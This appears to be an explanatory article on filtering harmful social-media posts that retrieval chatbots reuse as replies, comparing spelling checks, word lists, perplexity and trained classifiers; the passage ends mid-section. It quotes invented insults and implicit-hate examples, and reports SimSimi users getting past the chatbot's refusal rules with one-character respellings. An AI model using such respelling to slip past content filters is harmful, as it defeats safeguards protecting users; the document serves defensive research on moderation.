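# Filtering harmful social-media posts that chatbots reuse as replies

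## How chatbots reuse public posts, and what spelling-based cleaning removes

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. Some chatbots compose each reply word by word, while retrieval chatbots select existing text from a stored collection or a live search. That text is often a post from a social network or forum.

Public posts are useful as chatbot replies because they are short, sound like speech, and cover nearly everything people want to talk about, which no team writing rules by hand can match. Their weakness is quality. In *Towards an open-domain conversational system fully based on natural language processing*, Higashinaka, Imamura and colleagues (2014) wrote that retrieval from the web solved the problem of coverage, but they called Twitter "inherently noisy" and warned that suitable sentences are often hard to find.

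So builders clean the posts before the chatbot uses them. The simplest method, spelling-based cleaning, removes markup (such as hashtags and links), duplicates, and posts with too many misspelled words. It doesn't check what a post means, so a threat or a home address in good English gets through, and the chatbot may then send it to a stranger as its own remark.

A typical retrieval chatbot works in five stages. It turns the user's message into a search, retrieves candidate replies (posts it may use as its answer), filters some out, scores the rest for how well they fit the conversation, and prints or speaks the highest-scoring one. XiaoIce, a Chinese social chatbot from Microsoft, is a large example. According to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), it retrieves up to 400 candidates from its store of past exchanges, ranks them with a model trained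 on replies that people had graded from 0 to 2, and picks at random among those above a set score. If it finds nothing suitable, it uses a line that an editor wrote in advance.

Chatbots filter posts at different times. XiaoIce's developers clean its stored posts before anyone talks to it, so they can inspect them. A chatbot that searches Twitter live has only the seconds between question and answer to filter a post that none of its developers has seen.

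### From stored pairs to the Alexa Prize

Filtering before ranking goes back at least to a 2010 method called "learning to chat", which *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation* (2014) describes as an early step towards chatbots built on large stores of dialogue. *Dialog System Using Real-Time Crowdsourcing and Twitter Large-Scale Corpus* (Bessho, Harada and Kuniyoshi, 2012) presented a system built on 1.2 million pairs of Japanese tweets, each pair a post and a reply to it. When a user typed a message, the program found the most similar pair and returned its reply. If even the best match was poor, the program forwarded the message to another person, who answered believing that the chatbot was talking to them.

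Bessho and colleagues cleaned the tweets with regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of characters, to delete mentions of other users (an @ sign followed by a name), quote markers such as "RT", hashtags and links. The researchers describe no check on what the replies said. Thirty people then rated a sample of replies for naturalness and for whether a reply was so vague that it would answer almost anything, but not for harm. In one of the published conversations, a user feels feverish and worries about flu, and the system replies that antiviral drugs only work within 48 hours of infection. This medical advice came from an unknown tweeter, and the system had no means of checking it.

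Other teams were already filtering by content in 2015 and 2016. Prakash, Brockett and Agrawal (2016), in *Emulating Human Conversations using Convolutional Neural Network-based IR*, started with 17.62 million pairs of tweets and kept 9.56 million. They dropped every pair whose reply contained a person's name, a link or a hashtag, and every pair with adult, politically sensitive, ethnic-religious or otherwise contentious material. These filters removed 46% of the pairs, but the paper gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many were removed for offensive content and how many for containing a link. In Japan, Koshinda, Inaba and Takahashi (2015), in *Building a Dialogue Agent using Utterances from Twitter*, filtered tweets with seven rules, one of which removed sentences with personal names or pronouns, and then scored what remained with a trained model. XiaoIce's developers rightly list personal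 information, inappropriate content and spelling mistakes as separate reasons for removing a pair.

Cleaning by form continued, however. *EVA* (2021), a paper on a Chinese system that learns to write replies from social-media dialogue, lists hate speech, profanity and private information among the faults of such text. It gives nine cleaning rules. Some delete platform tags and links, split long conversations or cut repeated phrases, and others cover length, advertisements and stock responses. None of the nine targets hate speech or private information. The only filter for abuse is a word list, which removes any dialogue containing a banned word.

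The Alexa Prize let the public talk to systems like these. Amazon announced the 2.5-million-dollar contest in September 2016, asking university teams to build "socialbots", chatbots for casual talk, that could hold a coherent conversation for 20 minutes. Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) report in *Alexa Prize* that eighteen teams were chosen and fifteen went live. From May 2017, anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" to reach a random, unidentified bot, then rate it from one to five. Customers spent over 40,000 hours talking to the bots during the 2017 contest. When a bot reused a tweet as a reply, they heard it at home in Alexa's voice, without the thread it came from.

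*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Amazon monitored bots' replies for profane or offensive content, at first with a word list. When a bot produced such a reply, Amazon took it offline for at least six hours. The paper reports that these incidents remained infrequent, but a word list misses offensive replies that contain none of its words.

The contest has since changed focus. When Amazon Science announced the winners of the fifth socialbot round, it credited the teams with "harnessing the potential of large language models". Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the university contest that ran from December 2025 concerns software agents. Systems that summarise posts have partly replaced systems that repeat them, but both start from the same kind of posts.

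### RubyStar, step by step

RubyStar was one of two entries from Carnegie Mellon University in 2017. Its paper, *RubyStar* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2017), gives an unusually good account of how the system handled tweets. The system tried hand-written templates first, then Evi, Amazon's question-answering service. If neither had an answer, it sent the message to a group of neural networks and to a live search of Twitter.

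In one worked example, a user asks how Neil Gorsuch, then a new US Supreme Court justice, did in his confirmation hearings. A tool called TAGME picks out the people, places and concepts in the question and links each to a Wikipedia article. It links "Neil Gorsuch" to the article on him, and "confirmation" to "Advice and consent", the article on the Senate's power to approve appointments. RubyStar then searches Twitter for tweets that contain his name and either "Advice and consent" or "confirmation". It takes the top hundred English results from the past seven days, because Twitter's search service would supply no more than a hundred.

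RubyStar then cleans the tweets by stripping out hashtags, emoticons, mentions and links and dropping duplicates, which leaves 48. Most of the 52 removed tweets were presumably duplicates, since deleting a hashtag only shortens a tweet and many people repost the same headline. Next, RubyStar drops tweets with too many misspelled words. Liu and colleagues give two signs of misspelling, odd non-English characters and stretched words as in "It's sooooo hoooot!", but they do not say how many misspelled words are too many. Twenty-six tweets remain, including "supreme court regain conservative tilt with Gorsuch confirmation", and RubyStar picks one at random.

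| Step | Tweets left | What the step tests |
|---|---|---|
| Find entities, search Twitter | 100 | Whether a tweet contains the search terms, is in English and is under a week old |
| Strip markup, drop duplicates | 48 | Whether the text contains markup, or repeats another tweet |
| Drop misspelled tweets | 26 | Whether the words look like standard English |
| Pick at random | 1 | Nothing |

The search takes some account of content, but it establishes only that a tweet is about Gorsuch's confirmation. An invented tweet such as "Anyone who supports the Neil Gorsuch confirmation is too stupid to be allowed a vote" would go into the final pool because it has the right search terms, no markup and no spelling mistakes. Another invented tweet, "Sooooo proud of Neil Gorsuch 2day, gr8 confirmation hearing!!", would probably be removed for its spelling. No step checks what a tweet's author is claiming,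 whom the tweet might hurt, or whether it is a decent thing to say to the person who asked.

The spelling test also missed some spelling errors. One of RubyStar's published replies opens with "you know that feeing where you wanna cry", and another includes the words "i dog even have enough to save for a dolls house". "Dog" must be a slip for "don't", but it is a real English word, so a check of single words accepts it.

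Choosing a tweet at random increases the risk, because no ranking step moves harmful tweets down the list. If one of 26 remaining tweets is harmful, the chance of picking it is just under 4%. Over twenty searches, each with one harmful tweet among 26, the chance of picking at least one is about 54%.

Liu and colleagues say they used the spelling step because Twitter's language sometimes differs from ordinary English and suits a socialbot badly. That is a sensible concern about readability, since a synthetic voice has to read the text aloud, but they never offered the step as a safety measure. They also mention a later "content filter" that eliminated "incoherent or questionable candidates" from all of RubyStar's sources. They do not explain what counted as questionable or how the filter recognised it. It may have been a word list, since Amazon gave every team one, or something better. They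 also gave RubyStar the persona of a nine-year-old girl to keep conversations off politics and pornography. RubyStar as a whole may well have stopped posts that its Twitter search let through.

If several replies passed the content filter, RubyStar ranked them first by source and then by likely engagement. For the engagement ranking, Liu and colleagues trained a model to distinguish Reddit comments with scores above 200 from comments with a score of zero. It classified 79.7% of test comments correctly. Most of its improvement over the 50% expected from guessing came from the comment's context, such as the votes for the post above it. With the comment's words alone, accuracy was about 60%. Even a perfect version of this model would only predict popularity, so it could still rank a popular but vicious joke highly.

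The scale was considerable for a student project. Between May 15 and June 30, 2017, Liu and colleagues collected 15,084 sessions, with an average rating of 2.57 out of 5. About a fifth of the replies came from Twitter: 20.7% in the conversations that users rated lowest and 22.3% in those they rated highest. At an average of ten to seventeen turns a session, this means tens of thousands of replies from strangers' tweets in under seven weeks. Users evidently did not mind the tweets much, on the whole. But an average rating is a poor instrument for detecting rare harm. If one Twitter reply in a thousand had been cruel, a few dozen people would have heard it and the figures would look the same. (One user did complain that the bot "didn't care about my life". The paper does not trace the remark to a source.)

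Carnegie Mellon's 2018 entry, which had the same faculty adviser, suggests that the people involved came to want more filtering. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018), in *Tartan*, still searched Twitter and removed hashtags and emoticons, but they then put the tweets through "an extra layer of profanity filtering", citing the amount of profanity and political argument on the site. They also list "inappropriate" and "ungrammatical" as separate grounds for rejecting a reply. Another 2017 team went further and, according to *Alana*, turned to "clean" sources such as news after Reddit and Twitter data produced inappropriate and boring replies. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, report that in 2018 Amazon began supplying the teams with a detector for sensitive content.

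### Would perplexity have helped?

Liu and colleagues did plan to replace the count of misspelled words. They proposed to train a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next, on transcripts of conversations, and to score tweets by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly such a model predicts a text. For a text of N words to which the model gives the probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

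perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Suppose the model gives the three words of a short reply probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, the inverse of that is 1,000, and the cube root of 1,000 is the reply's perplexity, 10. Choosing blindly among ten equally likely words at every step would give the same perplexity. If a typing error with a probability of 0.00005 replaces the third word, the perplexity rises to 100.

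Perplexity under a language model trained on the transcripts would have been a better test of readability. It takes word order into account, so it would very likely have caught "i dog even have", which a word-by-word check misses. As a test of harm, it has the same weakness as the word-by-word check, because it still measures form. "You are an idiot" is a very predictable sentence, so its perplexity is low. If the transcripts contained hardly any abuse, the model would assign abusive words a low probability, and some insults would score badly for that reason. But an unusual surname or the name of a new film would also score badly, and an insult made of everyday words would still score well.

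### Counting a filter's mistakes

Comparing filters requires counting both the harmful posts they miss and the acceptable posts they remove. The three main measures are recall, the share of harmful posts that a filter catches; precision, the share of removed posts that were harmful; and the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the filter removes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 50 are harmful and 950 are acceptable, and the harmful posts are spelled no better or worse than the others. One filter tests spelling and removes 46% of all posts, about the proportion that RubyStar's spelling step removed in the Gorsuch example (22 of 48). A second filter tries to judge content.

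| | Harmful posts removed (of 50) | Acceptable posts removed (of 950) | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling filter | 23 | 437 | 46% | 5% | 46% |
| Content filter | 40 | 20 | 80% | 67% | 2% |

The spelling-based filter, which was not designed to find harm, removes 46% of harmful posts. It also removes 46% of acceptable posts, so harmful posts make up 5% of the pool both before and after cleaning. A chatbot that picks at random from the remaining posts is therefore as likely to say something harmful as it was without the filter. The content filter reduces the share of harmful posts to about 1%.

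The assumption about spelling could be wrong in either direction. Angry people may type carelessly, so a spelling filter would remove slightly more harmful tweets than assumed, but practised propagandists may type carefully, so it would remove fewer. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmful tweets RubyStar's data contained before or after cleaning, so the true figures are unknown.

Improving recall tends to reduce precision, and vice versa. Ram and colleagues found that their keyword lists had poor precision when broad and poor recall when carefully curated.

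Published figures need careful reading because studies count different things. Bessho and colleagues used recall (which they called "true positive rate") and the false-positive rate to compare 64 ways of matching a message to a stored pair. Their "positives" were natural-sounding replies, so high recall indicates good conversation and does not measure safety. Higashinaka and colleagues cite a finding that raters judged only 6% of the sentences retrieved from a filtered Twitter database inappropriate. Because this figure covers only sentences left after filtering, it does not show how many bad sentences the filters caught. Some of the 6% may also have been odd rather than harmful.

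### What can pass

Four kinds of harmful material can pass a spelling check, including open abuse and implicit hate. Open abuse consists of explicit insults, threats and sexual harassment, which pass if they are spelled correctly. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or swear words. For example, the invented sentence "Funny how the street got dirty the month those families moved in" would pass both a spelling check and a banned-word filter.

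Context-dependent harm comes from what a post replies to or who appears to say it, not just from its words. *A Scalable Chatbot Platform Leveraging Online Community Posts* (2020) describes a Korean chatbot that reuses forum comments. In its example, the message is "Broke up today", and one of the retrieved responses is "LOL". Nobody would remove "LOL" from a collection of comments for its wording, but it is hurtful as a reply to that message. Reusing replies outside their original setting is risky in general, because their meaning can depend on the relationship between the users. A jibe between old friends, for example, can offend when a chatbot repeats it to someone else. *Image-Grounded Conversations* (2017) estimates from a random sample of tweets that earlier history between the users affects about 46% of Twitter conversations.

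Private material is text that reveals something about an identifiable person, such as a name with an address or an illness. RubyStar's cleaning removed @-mentions but not ordinary names. When one user asked RubyStar about its favourite thing in the film *Wonder Woman*, it replied with a tweet thanking "chris" for taking the writer to see it. The user asked who Chris was, and Evi answered that Chris is short for Christopher, Christian, Christina and Christos.

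## Abuse in correct spelling, and what word lists miss

Open abuse is plain from a post's own words. It includes insults, threats, sexual content and profanity (swearing, aimed at anyone or not). Bad spelling is a separate property. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a study of the text that language models learn from, defines "toxic" text as profane, explicit, insulting or threatening, and "quality" text as text that resembles sources already known to be good.

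Spelling and harm combine in four ways. The posts in this table are invented.

| Post | Spelling | Harmful? | What a spelling filter does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bakery by the station has reopened." | Standard | No | Keeps it | Yes |
| "You are a useless coward and nobody likes you." | Standard | Yes | Keeps it | No |
| "happy bday cuzzz luv u loadsss" | Nonstandard | No | Removes it | No |
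| "ur a usless c0ward lolll" | Nonstandard | Yes | Removes it | Yes |

The filter gets two of the four right, but only by coincidence. In a collection of mostly harmless posts, most of what it removes will be harmless, like the birthday message.

### Disguised swearing

The filter does help somewhat with the last row. People often alter swear words to get past automatic filters. *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, by Sood, Antin and Churchill, gives examples such as "@ss", "biatch" and "shiiiit", and reports that filters based on word lists have very poor recall partly because they miss such forms. RubyStar's spelling step looked for odd characters and stretched words, so it would have counted at least "shiiiit" as misspelled. A spelling filter can therefore stop some of the disguised swear words that a word list misses, while the list stops the dictionary forms that the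 spelling filter lets through.

RubyStar dropped only tweets with "too many" misspelled words, so abuse with a single disguised word could get through. The invented sentence "You are a c0ward and everyone at school knows it" has one misspelled word in ten. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove every ten-word post with a single typing error.

In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people respell words to get past a chatbot's rules. They studied SimSimi, a commercial retrieval chatbot dating from 2002. Users teach SimSimi by typing in a question and a suitable answer, and it selects its replies from 141.6 million of these pairs. The main dataset held 6,254,261 English messages from 168,305 users, each paired with SimSimi's reply.

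Nobody had labelled those six million pairs, so Song and colleagues used SimSimi's own refusals to find offensive messages. When its rules detect inappropriate text, SimSimi gives a stock answer such as "I will not answer that sentence". It did so in 319,059 pairs, or 5.1%. The researchers then looked at up to three messages that the same user sent next. They counted a message as an attempt to evade the rules if it differed from the refused one by fewer than three single-character changes, such as "sûck" after "suck". They found 26,930 attempts, or 8.4% of the number of refusals. SimSimi gave an ordinary answer to 73.55% of these attempts, or about 19,800.

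A tiny change of spelling usually got past SimSimi's rules. The count of attempts is rough, because it leaves out people who disguised the word the first time and were never refused. It may also include some innocent messages, since SimSimi's users write only about 15 characters on average and unrelated short words can differ by just two letters, as "sex" and "yes" do. A spelling check like RubyStar's might have caught "sûck", because "û" is not an English letter.

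A smaller dataset from the same study gives better evidence of what a retrieval chatbot might repeat. It held 40,152 of the pairs that users had taught SimSimi. Ten users judged each pair, and 25.38% of the pairs were rated offensive. In one offensive pair, the question is "How are you" and the answer is a sexual proposition made entirely of everyday words, which neither a spelling filter nor a list of swear words would stop.

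Song and colleagues also built SimMask, a detector meant to withstand altered spelling. During training, a program hides random words in each sentence, and the model learns to represent the full and masked sentences in nearly the same way. It also learns from labelled Wikipedia comments which sentences are toxic. When the hidden word is a swear word, the model has to rely on the rest of the sentence, so respelling a swear word should later have less effect on its classification.

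On 10,000 sentences that users had taught SimSimi, SimMask was 74.4% accurate, slightly below the 74.6% that a program would score by calling every sentence harmless. The published precision and recall are averages over the offensive and harmless sentences, but the figures for each group can be calculated from them. SimMask caught about 80% of the offensive sentences and wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless ones, so roughly half of its flags were correct. BERT, a standard model trained on the same comments without the masking, caught more of the offensive sentences (about 85%) but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (about 40%).

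To test robustness, the researchers corrupted 30% of the words in a set of Wikipedia comments by deleting, swapping or replacing characters. SimMask's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by 4.5%, compared with 8.2% for BERT. But F1 fell by only 4.9% for SimCSE, a similar training method that doesn't mask words, so masking probably contributed little to the robustness.

### Who else spells this way

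Nonstandard spelling also marks dialect, youth speech and second-language writing, so filtering it out can remove harmless posts. The best evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that millions of people in the United States speak. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) quote a harmless complaint about a phone battery: "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" Here "den" is "then", and "finna", from "fixing to", means "about to". A word-by-word spelling check would probably reject "af" and "finna", two of the seven words, but it would accept "den" because that is also a word for an animal's lair.

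The tweet might not reach a spelling check. The popular language-identification program langid.py classified it as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. RubyStar requested only English tweets from Twitter, so it could not have retrieved a tweet that Twitter classified as Danish.

Blodgett and O'Connor tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets. Half the tweets used language typical of African American neighbourhoods and half used language typical of white ones, according to a statistical model built from tweet locations and census data. Nearly all the tweets were in English. The table gives the percentage each tool recognised as English.

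| Tool | Up to 5 words: African American | Up to 5 words: white | Over 15 words: African American | Over 15 words: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

In tweets of over 15 words, the gap shrinks to under two points for IBM Watson and Microsoft Azure and reverses for Twitter's own tool. For langid.py it grows slightly, from 2.8 to 3.6 points. But short tweets are the ones that suit a chatbot, and 41.7% of the African American tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that if an analyst kept only the tweets that Twitter labelled English, African American opinions in very short tweets would appear 27% less often than they occur, relative to white opinions. A chatbot that picks its replies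 from the same tweets would have the same imbalance.

These tweets date from 2013 and the tools have since changed, but the general problem remains. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters for language, quality or toxicity on web text in African American English and mainstream white English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English text. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that trained abuse classifiers also tend to flag tweets in African American English more often, so a filter that judges content isn't automatically fairer.

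The evidence on second-language writers is thinner. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied the kind of quality filter used for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to about 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. A low exam mark lowered an essay's quality score by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a high mark raised it by about 0.03. The essay question affected the score more than the exam mark did. This suggests only a mild penalty for weaker English, but the comparison didn't include native speakers, and people write exam essays far more carefully than tweets. The same filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, which suggests that good form reveals little about content.

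The argument about young people is based on the filter's rules. RubyStar's filter counts stretched words as misspelled regardless of the message's content, and such words are common in friendly teenage messages.

### The word list

The usual next step is a word list, which removes any post that contains a banned word. Lists need little computation, are fast enough for a live search, and are easy to explain because anyone can see which word caused a removal. The words in a post are also more closely related to harm than its spelling is.

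*Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2018) describes Amazon's test of a list of over 800 words covering profanity, hate, sexual content and insults. Amazon applied the list to 5,929 utterances from its own chatbot contest. Human annotators had marked 1,517 of them as sensitive, a category that included insults, violence, racism and sexual remarks. The list had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 24.6%.

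In other words, it caught about 373 sensitive utterances with only two or so false alarms, and missed about 1,144. A builder who looked only at what the list had removed would think it nearly perfect. But sensitive utterances made up 25.6% of the set before filtering and still made up about 21% of what the list let through. (The best trained model in the same study had a recall of 92%.)

Many of the posts that the list missed were obviously abusive. One was "why don't you get a life you sicko", which is spelled correctly. Another was "Z is the devil", where Z stands for a name that the paper withholds.

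The 24.6% figure may not hold for posts a chatbot retrieves, because it comes from utterances that resemble what people say to a bot more than what they post in public. Half of them have four words or fewer, and one example, "tell me something dirty", is a request that would make little sense as a tweet. Posts are usually longer (the median in a Twitter dataset from the same study is 12 words), which gives a list more chances to find a match, so its recall on retrieved posts could be higher. Khatri and colleagues report the list's precision and recall only for the contest utterances, so the size of any difference is unknown.

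### Why adding words doesn't solve it

A longer word list catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless posts. In an example from Khatri and colleagues, leaving "devil" off the list lets "Z is the devil" through, but adding it causes false positives. The filter would then block any mention of the film *The Devil Wears Prada*, a recipe for devil's food cake, and the phrase "speak of the devil". The words already on a good list are mostly ones that people rarely use innocently, and the words left to add are increasingly ordinary.

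Suppose that adding fifty everyday words to Amazon's list caught another 200 of the sensitive utterances but also blocked 300 harmless ones. Recall would rise from 24.6% to about 38%, while precision would fall from 99.4% to about 65%. The longer list would still miss most of the sensitive utterances, and about a third of what it removed would be harmless.

Some builders accepted the loss of harmless content. Sounding Board, the University of Washington chatbot that won the 2017 Alexa Prize, filtered out profanity and also harmless phrases that often occur in offensive remarks, such as "your mother". *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) does not report how much harmless content this removed. Losing every post about somebody's mother may be acceptable for a chatbot with plenty of other material. It would be harder to accept if the chatbot searched for posts on whatever the user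 had just mentioned, because a user who wanted to talk about their mother would get nothing.

Sounding Board also checked its finished replies and replaced any swear word with a random harmless noun. According to Fang and colleagues, this often had a comic effect. The replacement removes the obscenity but can leave an insult, as in "You are a worthless teapot."

Even a list that contains no ordinary words can remove a great deal of harmless text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the list used to clean C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. The list was originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic, and only 31% of the pages fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed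 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in white-aligned English. These percentages would probably be lower for tweets, which are shorter and so have fewer chances to contain a banned word, but the difference between varieties of English could well remain.

C4's list also let respelled words through. Deas and colleagues asked speakers of African American English to judge texts in that dialect from the cleaned version of C4. The speakers considered 28.9% of these texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and many of those contained respelled or starred-out versions of words on the list. The speakers often disagreed about what was appropriate, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

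*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic moderation tool of the video-streaming site Twitch, by sending over 107,000 comments through private test channels. Like a filter on a live Twitter search, AutoMod has to work within moments. On some datasets it let through up to 94% of hateful messages, but it removed all of them when the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or to express pride. AutoMod evidently depended heavily on particular words.

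### How much harm survives

No published study appears to have run social-media posts through a spelling filter and counted how many of the remaining posts were harmful. The closest measurements come from web text collected to train language models, where developers use similar filters on a much larger scale.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two filters that keep text resembling examples of good writing. They used web sentences that mention a named person, and measured how many of the sentences flagged as harmful by word lists or toxicity classifiers each filter kept. The filter trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about nine in ten of the flagged ones (90.5% in the paper's table, 93.5% in its text). The other filter, trained on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both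 filters therefore raised the share of flagged sentences, the second by about a quarter.

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) tested perplexity, the measure that Liu and colleagues had hoped to use for RubyStar. The study ranked 5.8 million web pages by perplexity and compared the best third with the worst third. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 0.42% of the best third and 3.11% of the worst, so filtering by perplexity helped with sexual content. It made much less difference to hate speech. One detector found hate speech on 5.77% of pages in the best third and 5.66% in the worst, and another found it on 3.47% and 5.09%.

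Adding a word list improves filtering mainly for sexual content. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered web archive, and from C4 and FineWeb, two collections filtered using both quality rules and banned words. The table shows the percentage of pages the model labelled toxic.

| Type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
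|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| All types | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The three samples contain different pages, so this is not a before-and-after comparison. The labels are also imperfect, as the labelling model found 79% of the pages that experts had judged toxic. Still, the pattern fits what is on the list. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran C4's list over their own set of sentences from the web, the five words it matched most often were all about sex or the body.

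## Hateful and demeaning posts without slurs

Word lists work best on swearing and sexual terms, but implicit hate demeans a group without using either. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language that disparages people for a protected characteristic, such as race or gender. A chatbot builder needs a definition that covers any group, because a sneer at people who left school early can hurt whoever hears it, even though schooling is not a protected characteristic.

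Profanity alone doesn't make a post hateful. Someone who swears over lost keys, for example, demeans nobody. Quoting hate to condemn it, which researchers call counter-speech, isn't hateful either. In the invented post "My teacher said girls can't do physics, and she was wrong", the writer repeats a sexist claim in order to reject it.

Political opinion is harder to separate from implicit hate. An opinion is usually about what a government should do, while implicit hate is about what a kind of person is like. "The city should take fewer refugees until it has built more schools" (invented) is an opinion. "Since the refugees came, nobody here leaves a door unlocked" (also invented) implies that refugees as a group steal. But hate can also be expressed as a policy proposal. ElSherief and colleagues count "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" as hateful because the policy would take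 opportunities away from people because of their race. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, identifies telling hostility to a group from criticism of a policy as a central difficulty in labelling.

### The main forms

Implicit hate passes a spelling check whenever its author can spell. It gets past a word list for reasons that depend on its form.

A stereotype attributes a trait to a whole group, as the sentence about unlocked doors does. The only distinctive word in that sentence is "refugees", and a word list that banned the names of groups would also block news, history and posts by members of those groups about themselves.

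Coded terms, or "dog whistles", are expressions that insiders understand and outsiders overlook. ElSherief and colleagues give as examples the hashtag #WPWW, for "white pride world wide", and triple brackets, an antisemitic symbol, as in "(((they)))". A builder can list known codes, but extremists can coin new ones, and banning a code made of everyday words also blocks posts that use those words innocently. Cleaning the text can make hateful posts harder to detect. RubyStar deleted hashtags, so a post ending in #WPWW would have lost the clearest sign of its meaning and kept the rest. A program that also stripped punctuation would turn "(((they))) planned this" into "they planned this".

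Irony reverses the literal meaning of a sentence. One tweet in *Latent Hatred* reads "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", mocking Disney for supposedly employing only foreigners. None of these words belongs on a blocklist, and a sincere post could use them all.

A dehumanising comparison likens people to animals, diseases or things. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, give the example of saying that a group "belong in a zoo". A word list containing "zoo" would catch that sentence, but it would also catch harmless posts about family trips to the zoo. Some comparisons don't mention the victims. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, interpret the sentence "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" as an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard.

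Backhanded praise is a compliment that rests on a low opinion of the person or group. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) quotes a statement that a group has been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment", but not much else. Wang and colleagues give the example "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that". Both use positive words, so a list of banned words would have to include "good" and "brave" to catch them.

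### Hard cases

The word list and all four trained models in Amazon's 2018 study failed to flag the sentence "You've done so well for someone with your education level." Khatri and colleagues attribute the failure to sarcasm, which is only part of the difficulty because the remark is just as patronising when the speaker means it kindly. It implies that people with that level of education usually do badly.

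Whether the sentence is hate depends on the definition. Röttger and colleagues' list of protected characteristics includes age, disability, race, religion and sex, but not education. Under their definition, the sentence is rude but not hateful, unless "education level" stands in for race or national origin. Under the wider definition, it is implicit hate because it demeans everyone with little schooling. A chatbot should not say it under either definition.

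The table applies the wider definition to some other posts. The first comes from *HateCheck* and the rest are invented.

| Post | Verdict | Fit for a chatbot to repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| "Artists are parasites to our society." | Open abuse; "non-hateful" in *HateCheck*, because artists are not a protected group | No |
| "They let women fly the plane now, so I've updated my will." | Implicit hate in the form of a joke | No |
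| "Asian kids don't even need to revise for maths." | Disputed: a compliment, but also a stereotype | Better not |
| "My teacher said girls can't do physics, and she was wrong." | Counter-speech | Yes |

The headline "three Muslims convicted", one of the hateful tweets that ElSherief and colleagues' best detector missed, is a harder case because a court reporter could write the same words. They become hateful when an account chooses which crimes to post about based on the criminals' religion, and a chatbot that retrieves a single post can't detect that pattern.

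### Three test sets

Many earlier collections of hate speech came from searches for offensive words, so they contained little implicit hate. ElSherief and colleagues instead collected tweets from organisations that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil-rights group, lists as hate groups. They chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideological clusters. These accounts posted 4.7 million tweets, retweets and replies between 2015 and 2017. The researchers kept tweets with words typical of each ideology. To select tweets that simple filters miss, they then discarded any that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a term from two lists of swear words and slurs.

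Crowd workers judged 4,909 of these tweets implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful and 13,291 neither. Trained assistants then confirmed 4,153 of the implicitly hateful tweets and sorted them by form. Of these, 35% were grievances (claims that the majority is the real victim), 28% were incitement (which includes praise for hate groups) and 25% were stereotypes. Only 3% were ironic, though ordinary users may well joke more than organised hate groups do.

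Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google, caught 61% of the implicit hate, and about half of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The best version of BERT, trained on the new data, caught 73%, and 68% of the tweets it flagged were hateful. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 of the tweets that this version missed and found coded symbols in 15 and irony in another 15.

*HateCheck* shows where a detector fails, which a single overall score does not. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases, grouped into 29 tests of different abilities. Eighteen tests contain hate, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector classified correctly on four of the tests. The two BERT models were trained on different Twitter datasets, and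 SiftNinja is a commercial product.

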